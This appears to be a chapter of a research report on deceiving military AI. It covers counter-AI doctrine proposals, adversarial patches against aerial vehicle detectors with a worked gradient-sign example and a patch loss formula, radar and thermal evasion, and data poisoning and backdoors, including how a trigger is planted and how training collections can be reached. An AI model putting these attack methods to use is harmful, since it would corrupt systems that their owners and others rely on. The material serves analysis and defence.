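The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (October 2026), issued by its vice chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve, warns that constant observation makes "concealment and surprise increasingly difficult". Peck (2026), in *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure*, summarises the 46-page guide's advice as disrupting the enemy's command, striking it, assaulting it and continuing to work under attack. Also in October, Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reported that deception was becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. A drone that imitates a headquarters' radio traffic, for example, might fool either a person or a model.

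American units have tried ordinary deception of this kind. AFCEA's *Army Authorities Expect New Tools To Help Advance TiC 2.0* reports that the 101st Airborne Division has introduced decoy emitters that make a unit appear to be elsewhere, so that the enemy attacks the wrong place. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026), which Maurin attributes to Turner Shaw, describes a brigade that used physical decoys and emitters to imitate its own command post in a Pacific exercise. The essay says current Army doctrine aims deception at the enemy's "analytical mind", chiefly its intelligence section and commander. Shaw wants small units to learn deception too. Maurin would go further and connect deception at every level, from section to corps, in one system that also targets the enemy's classifiers.

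Chuck de Caro makes the most direct American case for counter-AI warfare in an opinion piece for C4ISRNET. De Caro, a former researcher for the Pentagon's internal think tank, wants a doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China with four approaches:

- Pollute the data from which Chinese language models learn.
- Study how PLA programmers communicate, in order to predict the flaws in what they build.
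- Exploit the biases of China's leaders, such as Xi Jinping's haste to modernise.
- Disable the computers with microwave weapons, or by cutting their power and cooling.

De Caro's example of pollution is to give weapons names that already have other, popular meanings. He points out that a search for "Flying Prostitute" finds the B-26 bomber of the Second World War, and suggests naming a new fighter after a celebrity so that Chinese analysts waste time on irrelevant pictures. This might confuse a keyword search, but a language model uses the surrounding words, and a text about engines and radar would still show that the name meant an aircraft. The trick would not affect a detector that looks for tanks in drone video, because it doesn't use their names. The second approach relies on Conway's law, the observation that organisations design systems that mirror their own lines of communication.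 De Caro illustrates it with the embarrassing launch of Google's image generator in 2024, which is weak evidence about the PLA. Cutting the cooling to a data centre is the most plausible of his ideas, but it has the least to do with AI because it would stop any software running there.

An article from the National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2026) describes a competition to "degrade and defeat adversary analytics" that is "ongoing and accelerating", though less familiar to soldiers than other kinds of military competition. A US Army statement distributed by DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, lists overcoming enemy deception among the Army's initiatives, along with "counter-sensing", which means denying an enemy the ability to collect information.

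American research programmes in this field are mostly defensive. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to develop defences against misleading inputs. Its researchers released public tools, including Armory, a test bed that exposes a model to known tricks and measures how much its performance drops. They also released a set of photographs of printed patterns made to fool detectors. These tools help a model's owner compare defences, but a model that does well against known tricks may still fail against a new one. A newer DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to test military AI under realistic conditions. DARPA's description of SABER gives its aims but no measured results. A separate programme, TrojAI, works on finding backdoors.

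Singer and Graham observe that Chinese companies sell tools for testing models as defences, but that users also learn from them how to pressure an opponent's algorithms. The same is true of GARD and SABER, because a red team has to learn to make printed patterns to check whether a tank detector resists them.

### NATO, Australia and Taiwan

The closest Western counterpart to the triad is in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a report from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It uses the same division into data, algorithms and computing power and examines how an enemy could attack each by cyber, physical or electromagnetic means. The think tank worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, but the report is a foresight study, not NATO doctrine. It draws on published documents, expert interviews, a closed workshop and invented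 scenarios.

Kunertova concludes that military AI's vulnerabilities are not fundamentally different in kind from existing cyber risks, though the consequences can be worse. She considers the human user more vulnerable than any of the three parts of the triad, because people fall for phishing, bring their own biases and lose skills as machines take over their work. She also warns that failures in complex AI systems are hard to tell apart from foreign interference, as in the earlier example of the owner who blames missed tanks on the weather. The study relies on expert judgment, so it can identify plausible dangers but cannot measure them.

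In October 2020 Jacob Simpson described a more concrete operation in The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence. It targets an enemy's "sensing grid", a network that combines information from every source into one picture. Separate algorithms process images, text and signals. Another combines their outputs, and others predict what the other side will do and recommend a response, so an early mistake affects every later step. Simpson proposes three tactics, aimed mainly at the stage that sorts activity into normal and abnormal.

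Simpson's first tactic is data poisoning. Nobody has data from a future war, so the owner of an AI system must train its models partly on simulations, which reflect what its intelligence staff believe. A deceiver who misleads those staff years earlier gets the owner to poison its own data. Hackers could also insert false data directly. The second tactic is evasion, in which the deceiver learns which signs the algorithm monitors and stays just below the level that triggers an alert. Simpson suggests an enemy might treat a sudden rise in Australian military transport flights as a sign of attack.

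The third tactic, model corruption, works on a system that keeps learning from live data. Suppose the owner's software flags any day on which flights exceed the average of the previous 30 days by more than 25%. The deceiver normally flies 20 a day and needs 40 for an attack, a jump that would set off an alert. If it flies 24 a day for 30 days, then 28 for 30 days, then 34 for 30 days, it can fly 40 on day 91 without exceeding the limit. This takes 780 extra flights. The owner could defeat the tactic by also comparing flights with a fixed figure from the previous year, which would have flagged 28 flights a day as 40% above normal.

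Simpson acknowledges that poisoning would help mainly in the first stage of a war, because he expects the targeted system to learn from its mistakes, and that rehearsing these tactics requires detailed knowledge of how the enemy built its system. His suggestion that one successful deception could permanently damage an enemy's trust in its AI is less convincing. The US military kept expanding Maven despite its many early errors in Somalia. Those errors may have been easier to forgive because no enemy had planned them, but armies evidently tolerate many errors from software they think will improve.

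A later essay on the same website, in The Forge, argues that Australia should specialise in breaking other countries' AI because it cannot afford to compete in building its own. It proposes two concepts, "Data Deserts" and "Inverse Logic", which would exploit an AI system's need for data and its reliance on predictable behaviour. The essay puts American spending on AI in 2022 at around $875 billion, but its own table gives $766.6 billion for the entire US defence budget that year and at most about $2.5 billion a year for military AI research. Australia would still be far behind on the correct figures, so the error weakens the essay's reliability more than its argument.

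*A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, by 張志威, makes a similar recommendation in Taiwan's naval journal. He worries about Chinese decision systems, with names that translate as "War Skull" and "Prophet", that fill in missing parts of the battlefield picture. Taiwan's navy plans to survive an opening attack by hiding, and software that can infer where hidden ships are would undermine that plan. He therefore urges the navy to develop ways to pollute the data and trick the software into making mistakes.

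### How much of this is doctrine

Doctrine, strictly defined, is the set of principles that an armed force formally approves to guide its units. The US Army publishes much of its own in field manuals. None of the Chinese, American or allied texts that propose acting on an enemy's models is published doctrine in this sense. Singer and Graham's account of the triad comes from a newspaper series. De Caro, Simpson and the Taiwanese author write as individuals, and The Forge carries a disclaimer that its articles do not necessarily reflect the Australian government's position. Reading Simpson's essay as Australian policy would be the same mistake that sceptics accuse Western readers of making about *PLA Daily*.

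The US Army's general rules come closest to covering the deception of AI detectors. Its 2019 deception manual allows for decoys that fool surveillance devices, and a March 2025 update to its main operations manual tells units to "protect against constant observation". That instruction covers all sensors, whether or not a model processes their output. In the Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'*, Richard Creed, who directs the office that writes its manuals, says that soldiers first learn to use new equipment, and afterwards "we can better determine what the doctrine should say". On that approach, a manual on misleading detectors would come after soldiers had experience of doing it.

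Secret plans may go further than published texts, which are a poor guide to them. An army loses little by announcing that it uses decoys, because a good decoy can still work on an enemy who expects decoys. A backdoor in an enemy's model loses its value as soon as the enemy finds out, since the enemy can retrain or replace the model. Armies would therefore say nothing about backdoors whether or not they had planted any. Kunertova recommends that NATO keep its sensitive AI systems opaque to its adversaries, which would leave outsiders knowing even less about what systems there are to deceive.

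## Adversarial patches: patterns that make a detector miss or misname an object

The photographs that DARPA's GARD researchers released show adversarial patches, which are printed or painted patterns that a computer has tuned to make a model miss or misname whatever carries them. A patch is a form of evasion, so unlike a backdoor trigger, it does not require tampering with the owner's training data. Patches have worked very well in digitally edited images but much less well on printed paper outdoors, and most of the dispute about their military value concerns that gap.

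### From training to evasion

Training changes a detector's parameters, whereas someone trying to mislead the finished detector leaves them fixed and changes the pixels. Both processes use the gradient, a list of numbers that gives how fast the result rises or falls as each adjustable quantity increases.

A toy example shows why this works so well. Imagine a very simple model that takes in 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies every pixel by either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results, which come to 0.8 for a picture of a tank. The gradient is simply the list of multipliers. The deceiver darkens every pixel with a positive multiplier by 0.05 and brightens every pixel with a negative one by 0.05:

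new picture = old picture − 0.05 × (sign of each pixel's gradient)

Changing one pixel lowers the score by only 0.00005, but changing all 10,000 lowers it by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector no longer reports the tank, although a person would barely notice the change. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.005.

Researchers call this one-step recipe the fast gradient sign method. A real detector's gradient changes as the picture changes, because the detector is not a plain sum. Stronger methods therefore take thousands of small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

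Changing every pixel requires access to the picture after the camera has taken it, and a deceiver with that access to the owner's network could do more damage in other ways. A patch avoids this problem by confining the changes to a small area, covered by a pattern that the deceiver can print and carry into the field. It makes up for the small area by allowing large changes within it.

### What the pattern has to achieve

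Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, set out the procedure for hiding cars from a detector that looks down from the air:

1. Fill the patch with random colours.
2. Paste it onto the cars in a set of overhead photographs, each time with slightly different size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise.
3. Run the detector and note the highest "objectness" score in each picture, which is its confidence that a box contains any object at all.
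4. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to the patch's colours, after adding two penalties.
5. Shift the colours slightly to lower the total, and repeat.

Written as a formula, the computer looks for the patch P that makes this number as small as possible:

L(P) = average of the highest score, over pictures and conditions + δ × NPS(P) + γ × TV(P)

NPS, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour lies from the nearest colour a printer can produce. TV, or total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, and penalising it discourages fine speckle that a camera would blur. Du and colleagues set the penalty weights δ and γ to 0.01 and 2.5. To make a detector misname an object, for instance by labelling a car as a truck, a deceiver replaces the objectness score with the score for the correct class.

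The averaging in the first term is meant to let the pattern survive unplanned angles and lighting, but it makes the pattern much weaker. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, September 2026) measured this loss on a model that labels each pixel as vehicle or background, using 24 overhead frames from a simulated city. Patterns tuned separately for each frame defeated the model in all 24, and the model also lost 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single pattern for every vehicle, height and position defeated the model in 58% of the frames, and in 42% when restricted to what a printer and camera could reproduce. With that restriction, the model lost only 3% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch.

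Demonstrations on single pictures are weak evidence that a pattern would work when painted on an army's vehicles. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) cut a detector's average precision on aircraft from almost 100% to under 7%, using patches that were about a third less conspicuous than the usual kind on a measure of colour difference. But they used only five photographs and made a new patch for each.

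### Working from a stand-in model

Du and colleagues assume that the deceiver has an exact copy of the detector, which researchers call a white-box setting. In war, the deceiver would more often have to collect its own pictures, train a substitute detector, tune the pattern against it and hope that the pattern "transfers", meaning that the real detector makes the same mistake.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, tested how much each piece of knowledge helps a deceiver. They trained a small network on part of a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs. The network classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then used the fast gradient sign method to alter 10,000 pictures that had not been used in training, under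 five assumptions about what the deceiver knows.

| What the deceiver knows | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Nothing | 18% |

Even a deceiver who knew nothing about the network cut its accuracy to little more than the 10% expected from guessing at random among ten classes. When the researchers blurred the stand-in model's training pictures to imitate a deceiver with a different camera, accuracy rose only to 20%.

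Zhang and colleagues warn that the numbers may not carry over to other models, and suspect that the pictures were so uniform that any stand-in model would resemble the original. They also altered every pixel, which a printed patch cannot do. Still, the test shows that keeping a model secret gives limited protection. They nevertheless advise the Pentagon to guard its models' parameters and training data, since every missing piece makes more work for the deceiver.

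Patches transfer less predictably than that test suggests. Shrestha and colleagues tuned a decal against one pixel-labelling model and one detector, then tried it on nine other models. They compared it throughout with an ordinary decal of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of putting any decal on a roof. In one run, the pattern raised the failure rate by 13 percentage points on the pixel-labelling model they had tuned it against, by 60 points on another they hadn't tuned it against, and by 2 points on a larger version of the first model. On the four detectors it never added more than 2.6 points, even on the one they had tuned it against. A deceiver who can't test a pattern on the owner's real model therefore can't count on it. An owner who fine-tunes a well-known public detector probably makes the deceiver's task easier, because the deceiver can start from the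 same detector.

### A patch is not camouflage

Unlike camouflage, which hides an object from both people and machines, an adversarial patch fools only the model. A person looking at the same image will see an aircraft with a garish pattern on top.

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, from TNO and the Dutch defence ministry, published the first study to apply patches to overhead surveillance, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020). They reasoned that camouflage nets are slow to spread over aircraft and often leave a recognisable outline. If software screens the video first, a human reviewer never sees an aircraft that the software has missed.

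The researchers tuned patterns on 2,200 overhead images, then pasted them onto aircraft in 850 others. Each pattern took about 30 hours to tune on one graphics card. For comparison, they also tested patches of random colours. They scored the detector against its own results on the clean images, so its baseline score was 100% by definition.

| Patch (width and height relative to the box around the aircraft) | Average precision with random colours | Average precision with tuned pattern |
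|---|---|---|
| 20%, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| 10%, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| 20%, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small patch is the more impressive result because it covers 1% of the box, and random colours of that size had little effect. Nearly half of the large patch's effect came from covering part of the aircraft. Wise and Plested object that the large patches extended beyond the aircraft's edges, so nobody could have mounted them. Adhikari and colleagues never printed a patch, though they expected a printed one to work about as well.

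### Printed patches on real cars

Du and colleagues printed an adversarial patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for a car's roof, and three strips, each 3.2 metres long, to lay on the ground around a parked car. They filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres.

On the street, the roof patches cut the detector's average score by 66% to 80%. In the car park, they cut it by 79% for a blue car in the shade but only 25% for a white car in the sun. If a car normally scores 0.9, the largest cut would lower its score to about 0.2, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. The smallest cut would lower the score only to 0.67, so the detector would still report the car.

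The ground strips worked best in computer tests, lowering scores by 81%, compared with 71% for the roof patch. Outdoors they did worse than the roof patch, lowering scores by 57% and 25% on the two cars the team tried. The team never printed a patch of random colours as a control. In the computer tests, random patches lowered scores by 22% to 51%, so some of the outdoor effect may come from simply covering the roof.

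Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran computer tests similar to Du and colleagues' and also found that the strips lowered scores more than the roof patch did. Their table of outdoor results repeats Du and colleagues' figures row for row, so it reports the same trial. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless cite it as independent evidence that patches weaken in print.

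### RAND's Jeep

The RAND team tried to hide a Jeep Wrangler on a desert property in California while a drone followed it at heights of up to 400 feet. They used several versions of Faster R-CNN, a common detector design, each fine-tuned on a different set of overhead pictures, and gave the deceiver full knowledge of them. In computer tests, a large patch cut the best version's average precision from 71% to 2%, while a random patch of the same size left it at 71%. The team then printed patches on sheets of paper up to four feet square, fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route.

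In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that they could not find a single frame in which a printed patch worked. The RAND report, published six months later, describes the same result as a limited effect. At about 100 feet, the patches made the detectors box the Jeep as two objects instead of one. Above that height the effect vanished because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The two accounts are compatible, since the detectors still found the Jeep when they boxed it as two objects.

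The main suspected cause is scale. One pattern was 160 pixels wide and was tuned on satellite images that showed 30 centimetres of ground per pixel, so in those images it would have covered a square 48 metres across, about 40 times the width of the sheet the team printed. Hartnett and colleagues also found that digitally shrinking the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size eliminated the effect. Random resizing during tuning did not help. Zhang and colleagues concluded from this that a patch against high-flying sensors might have to be as big as a football field, which would rule out using it on moving vehicles.

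The 100-foot limit applies only to these patches and this camera. Du and colleagues' patches had an effect at 130 and almost 200 feet, probably because the team tuned them on photographs of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights, and at roughly the size they would print. A deceiver can photograph its own streets and bases as often as it likes, but it can't choose the height from which the enemy's drone will look at them.

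Zhang and colleagues concluded that such methods pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, and that cheaper tricks often work better. But they studied only hiding and left false targets for later work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference, although decoys in Ukraine work by supplying false targets. In the Jeep trial, the printed patches did produce many false detections when photographed up close with a phone, so their failure to hide a Jeep does not show that they would fail as decoys.

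### The printable decal of 2026

The detectors used in the experiments of 2020 to 2022 have since had several generations of successors. Shrestha and colleagues ran the most careful recent test of how printing changes a pattern designed on a computer. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that their printer's colour range was about 46% less vivid than the one software usually assumes. They tuned a two-metre decal within that range, limited it to a flat panel found on real vehicles, and filtered out detail too fine for the camera. When each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, about seven elements of the pattern fall within it in each direction and blur together.

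Restricting the pattern to printable colours made it clearly stronger on three of six pixel-labelling models, and the researchers could not explain why. With a smaller decal of 1.2 metres, however, all the constraints together cut the success rate from 4.2% to 0.1%.

Height and angle mattered more than light. Against one pixel-labelling model, the two-metre decal, seen from almost directly above, succeeded in 69% of views from 19 to 30 metres up, 18% from 30 to 40 metres, and under 4% from 50 metres or more. It never worked at angles beyond 60 degrees from the vertical. Detectors were harder to mislead at every height. They missed 3% to 7% of vehicles that carried the pattern, but half to nine tenths of those misses were due to the presence of a decal, whatever its pattern. The same effect may explain part of the success of trials without a size-matched control, including Du and colleagues'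 outdoor trial.

Shrestha and colleagues then stuck printed decals on two toy vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitate a drone's view. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the decal never hid the vehicle. By the standard formula, a true success rate above 13.3% would produce such a blank less than 5% of the time:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3%

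The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test was too small to contradict it. The 13.3% limit may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If the pairs from each position all succeed or fail together, the formula has only seven independent trials and the limit rises to 35%.

### One exposed frame in a hundred

The same question about repeated pictures also applies to the RAND study's best-known calculation. If a patch hides a moving vehicle in 99% of video frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second still finds it once every 3.3 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues think that is often enough for good software to track the vehicle.

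According to its note, the calculation treats errors in different frames as uncorrelated. But successive frames show the vehicle from nearly the same height and angle and in nearly the same light, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Outdoor evidence also suggests this, since the same patch design cut a white car's score by 71% in one sunny place and by 25% in another. The table below keeps the 99% but assumes that each success or failure lasts for a while before the outcome is drawn at random again.

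| How long each success or failure lasts | Average gap between exposures | Chance of staying hidden for one minute | Chance of staying hidden for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | about 1 in 70 million | practically none |
| 1 second | 1 minute 40 seconds | 55% | 0.2% |
| 5 seconds | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 89% | 30% |
| 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 99% | 90% |

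The vehicle is exposed for 1% of the time in every row. If the exposures come in long runs, a drone that passes over in a minute will usually miss the vehicle, but any failure of the pattern lasts long enough to give the drone's owner a solid track. If errors are uncorrelated, as RAND assumes, exposures are frequent but last a single frame, which many systems would discard as a false alarm. Software that required three detections within the same second would raise an alert only about once every five minutes. RAND's 3.3 seconds is therefore close to the best case for the owner.

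The owner can shorten the runs by changing the drone's height, angle or zoom, which forces a fresh test of the pattern. Some methods for making patterns now try to fix this weakness. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-PGA* that tuning a pattern for its average performance leaves a few viewpoints at which it fails badly. They cover a whole vehicle with a pattern, search for the distance, angle and lighting at which it does worst, and tune it to do better there. In both computer and physical tests, this lowered detectors' average precision by roughly another 6% compared with the best rival method. They studied driverless cars and ground-level views, so the method's value against drones is still unknown. No aerial trial of a printed pattern has come close to hiding a vehicle in 99% of frames.

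### Heat, radar and sound

A printed pattern does little to a thermal camera, which records the heat that objects give off instead of the light they reflect. The heat a surface radiates is εσT⁴, where T is its temperature, σ is a constant and ε is its emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how readily the material radiates. Ink changes a surface's colour but barely changes its temperature or emissivity. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that warm or cold materials cannot simply copy a pattern designed for visible light, because they cannot reproduce its colours.

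Earlier infrared methods mostly cooled a surface or heated parts of it, and the result stayed fixed while the surroundings changed. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes panels with adjustable emissivity, so the pattern can change with the scene. At the same temperature, a panel with an emissivity of 0.5 radiates about half as much heat as one at 0.95. The panels would need special materials, power and control, making them much harder to produce than a printed sheet.

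Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from the echoes that a moving sensor collects, so a deceiver has to change the echoes to change the picture. The cheapest tool is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back where it came from. A reflector one foot wide can look as big to the radar as an object of 500 square metres.

Zhang and colleagues simulated such reflectors. They trained a detector to find and name ten types of military vehicle in radar images, and it reached an average precision of 57%. A reflector in the middle of each vehicle cut this to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its precision to 56%. They add that a reflector is a poor way to hide, because the bright spot may lead the detector's owner to send a camera. But retraining helps only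 an owner who knows about the reflectors and has examples of them, which a deceiver would try to prevent.

All of this work was done on a computer. As late as November 2025, *SAIPAS* (2025), which also only simulated its design for corner reflectors, stated that nobody had yet physically demonstrated an adversarial pattern against a model that recognises targets in radar images.

The RAND team also tested intercepted speech. A program that identifies speakers by voice got 82% of Mandarin clips right. Noise computed to mislead a different program, one that transcribes speech, reduced this to 70%. Plain static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate, which a listener would not notice, reduced it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had not tuned the computed noise against the speaker program, but it still supports their view that a deceiver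 should try the crude methods first.

### What the owner can do

A detector's owner can look for the patch itself. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, pasted ten published patches, some from the Dutch study, onto satellite images and trained a detector to find them. This patch detector scored 0.999 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. He then made 24 new patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone pictures. On average they lowered the vehicle detector's F1 from 0.55 to 0.38, but a patch detector found them with an F1 of 0.68, so the patches were easier to find than the bare vehicles.

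The patch detector did poorly on two black-and-white patches, with F1 scores of 0.12 and 0.13. Van Etten suggests that they differed too much from the mostly colourful patches in its training set. Colour can't be the whole reason, since other patches that he labels grey were among the easiest to find. Whatever the cause, a patch detector is reliable only for the kinds of patch that its owner has collected. A deceiver might also exploit it by spreading cheap patches over empty fields to trigger false alarms.

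Zhang and colleagues prefer two other defences. The first is to enlarge and shrink each image before the detector processes it, or to run separate detectors for different sizes, and compare the results. If a 10% change of size can cancel a patch, one pattern is unlikely to work at every size, so differing results are a reason for a person to check the image. This should work well against patches like RAND's, but nobody in these studies tried it against patterns tuned to withstand changes of scale.

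The other defence is sensor fusion, but the earlier comparison of voting rules showed that it works only as well as the owner's rule for combining the sensors. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of its three types of sensor had failed to identify her, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software also discarded the object's history each time it changed the classification, which it did at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping one continuous record of each object whatever its current label, which would also help the system use detections of a vehicle that appears in only a few frames.

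Two further defences have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits in most cases. The RAND team split the training data to produce three different models, so that the owner could switch if someone stole one. Each model was weaker because it had seen less data, and kept only 10% to 12% accuracy against a deceiver who knew nothing, compared with 18% for a single model trained on everything. Scrambling the pixels in a secret order made the deceiver's patterns much less effective, but it cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

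Once the detector's owner discovers a pattern, it can train the detector on examples and send out the update within hours, so a patch may work only until somebody notices it. Patches designed to produce no alert are hard to notice, so Zhang and colleagues want people to check the models' failures routinely. A deceiver would be unlikely to keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the owner found each new one within a few days.

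## Data poisoning: corrupting what an enemy model learns

Data poisoning corrupts the training that an owner relies on to counter patches, so that the owner builds the deceiver's error into its own model. A patch exploits weaknesses that the finished detector already has, whereas poisoning lets the deceiver choose a weakness and create it, perhaps years in advance. This is difficult because the deceiver has to get misleading pictures or labels into a collection that the owner assembles and guards.

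### Three aims

Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), sorts poisoning by what the deceiver wants. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. If the neighbour in the border case scrambled a large share of the labels, the owner's detector would do badly on every kind of vehicle. Targeted poisoning causes one chosen error, such as labelling one type of rocket launcher a lorry, and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. A backdoor causes its error only when a trigger is present, such as a mark on a tank's turret.

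The figures below are invented, for a case in which the owner tests on correctly labelled pictures and 1% of the vehicles in them are rocket launchers.

| Training data | All vehicles identified | Rocket launchers identified | Tanks with the mark identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Untargeted poisoning | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Targeted poisoning (launchers) | 84% | 5% | 85% |
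| Backdoor (mark on tanks) | 85% | 85% | 5% |

An ordinary test shows the owner only the first column, unless the owner breaks the results down by vehicle type or already suspects the mark.

Owners would probably refuse to field a detector that identified only 60% of vehicles, so untargeted poisoning mostly delays them and makes them less confident. Poisoning can do severe damage in the laboratory. Hershkovitz describes a 2018 study in which researchers poisoned the patient records used to train a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The recommended dose changed by an average of 93% for three quarters of the patients.

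### How a tank detector acquires a backdoor

Suppose that 20,000 of the owner's 100,000 pictures show tanks, and that the neighbour secretly added 200 of those. Each of the 200 shows a tank with a white triangle on its turret and is labelled "lorry".

Training then runs as usual. When the program reaches one of the 200 pictures, the detector at first outputs "tank", which doesn't match the label, so the loss is high. The program shifts the parameters to make "lorry" more likely. If the shift made the detector doubt tanks in general, the loss on the other 19,800 tank pictures would rise, and later steps would reverse it. A shift that ties the triangle to "lorry" meets no such correction, because no correctly labelled picture shows a tank with a triangle. The frequencies show why a few pictures can be enough:

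share of all tanks labelled "lorry" = 200 / 20,000 = 1%

share of tanks with a triangle labelled "lorry" = 200 / 200 = 100%

If the neighbour had put the same false labels on 200 ordinary tanks, the detector would only have become slightly less sure about tanks.

The owner's test can even favour the corrupted detector. If the owner sets aside a random tenth of its pictures for testing, about 20 of the triangle pictures will end up in the test set with their false labels. The scoring program will then mark the corrupted detector right for calling those tanks lorries and a sound detector wrong for calling them tanks.

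*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated a backdoor of this kind in a road-sign classifier, which mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carried a certain sticker. Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, which here is the share of marked tanks that the detector gets wrong. Hershkovitz reports that published backdoors often exceed 90%. The deceiver also needs the detector to ignore marks that merely resemble the trigger. If a patch of snow on a turret activated the backdoor, the owner would find ordinary tanks listed as lorries and look for the cause.

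Data poisoning does not always require false labels. In an experiment described in a U.S. Naval Institute article, students at Texas A&M University altered a few pixels in some pictures of stop signs and left the labels correct. The model came to associate the pixel pattern with stop signs, so a speed-limit sign with the pattern could make a self-driving car brake on a motorway. According to the article, the method had success rates of 100%.

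In the border case, the neighbour would paint the triangle on its lorries for a few years, let the owner photograph and correctly label them, and then paint the triangle on its tanks. This would probably work less well than false labels, because a detector can already recognise a lorry by its shape and gains little by also learning the triangle.

### Ways into the training data

Many large picture collections are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. A deceiver can buy an expired domain name and put different pictures at the old addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues calculated that about $60 would buy control of 0.01% of such a collection, or 40,000 pictures in a collection of 400 million.

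Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its text on a predictable schedule. A deceiver who edits a page just before the snapshot gets the false text into it, even if a volunteer corrects the live page soon afterwards. Hershkovitz writes that at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents were vulnerable to this. Carlini and colleagues showed that such attacks were feasible but did not carry one out. For datasets that list the web addresses of pictures, maintainers can guard against altered pictures by publishing a checksum with each address, a short code that no longer matches if the picture changes.

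An army's detector may inherit web data through a pretrained model and another army's mistakes through shared footage. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of video from the war. That is 57 years of continuous viewing, so people will never watch most of it closely. The U.S. Naval Institute article advises against sharing one dataset among several weapons, because a single corruption would affect them all. But separate datasets cost far more, and a shared dataset gives its several owners more chances to notice something odd.

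Armies also hire people to draw boxes and choose labels. Hershkovitz estimates that coordinated mislabelling by 3% to 5% of the labellers could systematically change a model. He bases this on research into Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, where 25% to 35% of responses looked unreliable, though not necessarily malicious. His estimate may hold for a general loss of accuracy, but it seems too low for a backdoor. Suppose the triangle pictures reach the owner without labels, the owner hands them out at random and the neighbour has bribed 5% of the labellers. Then only about 10 of the 200 get a false label, and the other 190 teach the model the correct answer. The bribed labellers would need to choose which pictures they label, which Hershkovitz notes malicious workers on crowdsourcing platforms can do.

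An insider who can write to the collection can add both the pictures and their labels, so the attack doesn't depend on luck. Hershkovitz includes agents whom a state places in a foreign laboratory or contractor. Placing such agents is ordinary espionage, which armies already guard against.

### Pictures that the enemy supplies

The neighbour partly controls how its tanks look when the owner photographs them, so it can influence the collection without accessing the owner's network or bribing anyone.

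Stephan Pikner proposed a plan for data poisoning in Military Review, a professional journal of the US Army, in 2021. He imagined a war in 2035 against a rival that uses hidden sensors and long-range missiles to keep American forces out of a region. He expected the rival to train targeting software on every trace that American units leave, including heat, radio traffic, contracts with local firms and soldiers' posts on social media. He wanted the Army to start influencing those training sets in peacetime. Special teams would record all the traces that American units left on exercises and deployments, so that the Army would know what the rival could see.

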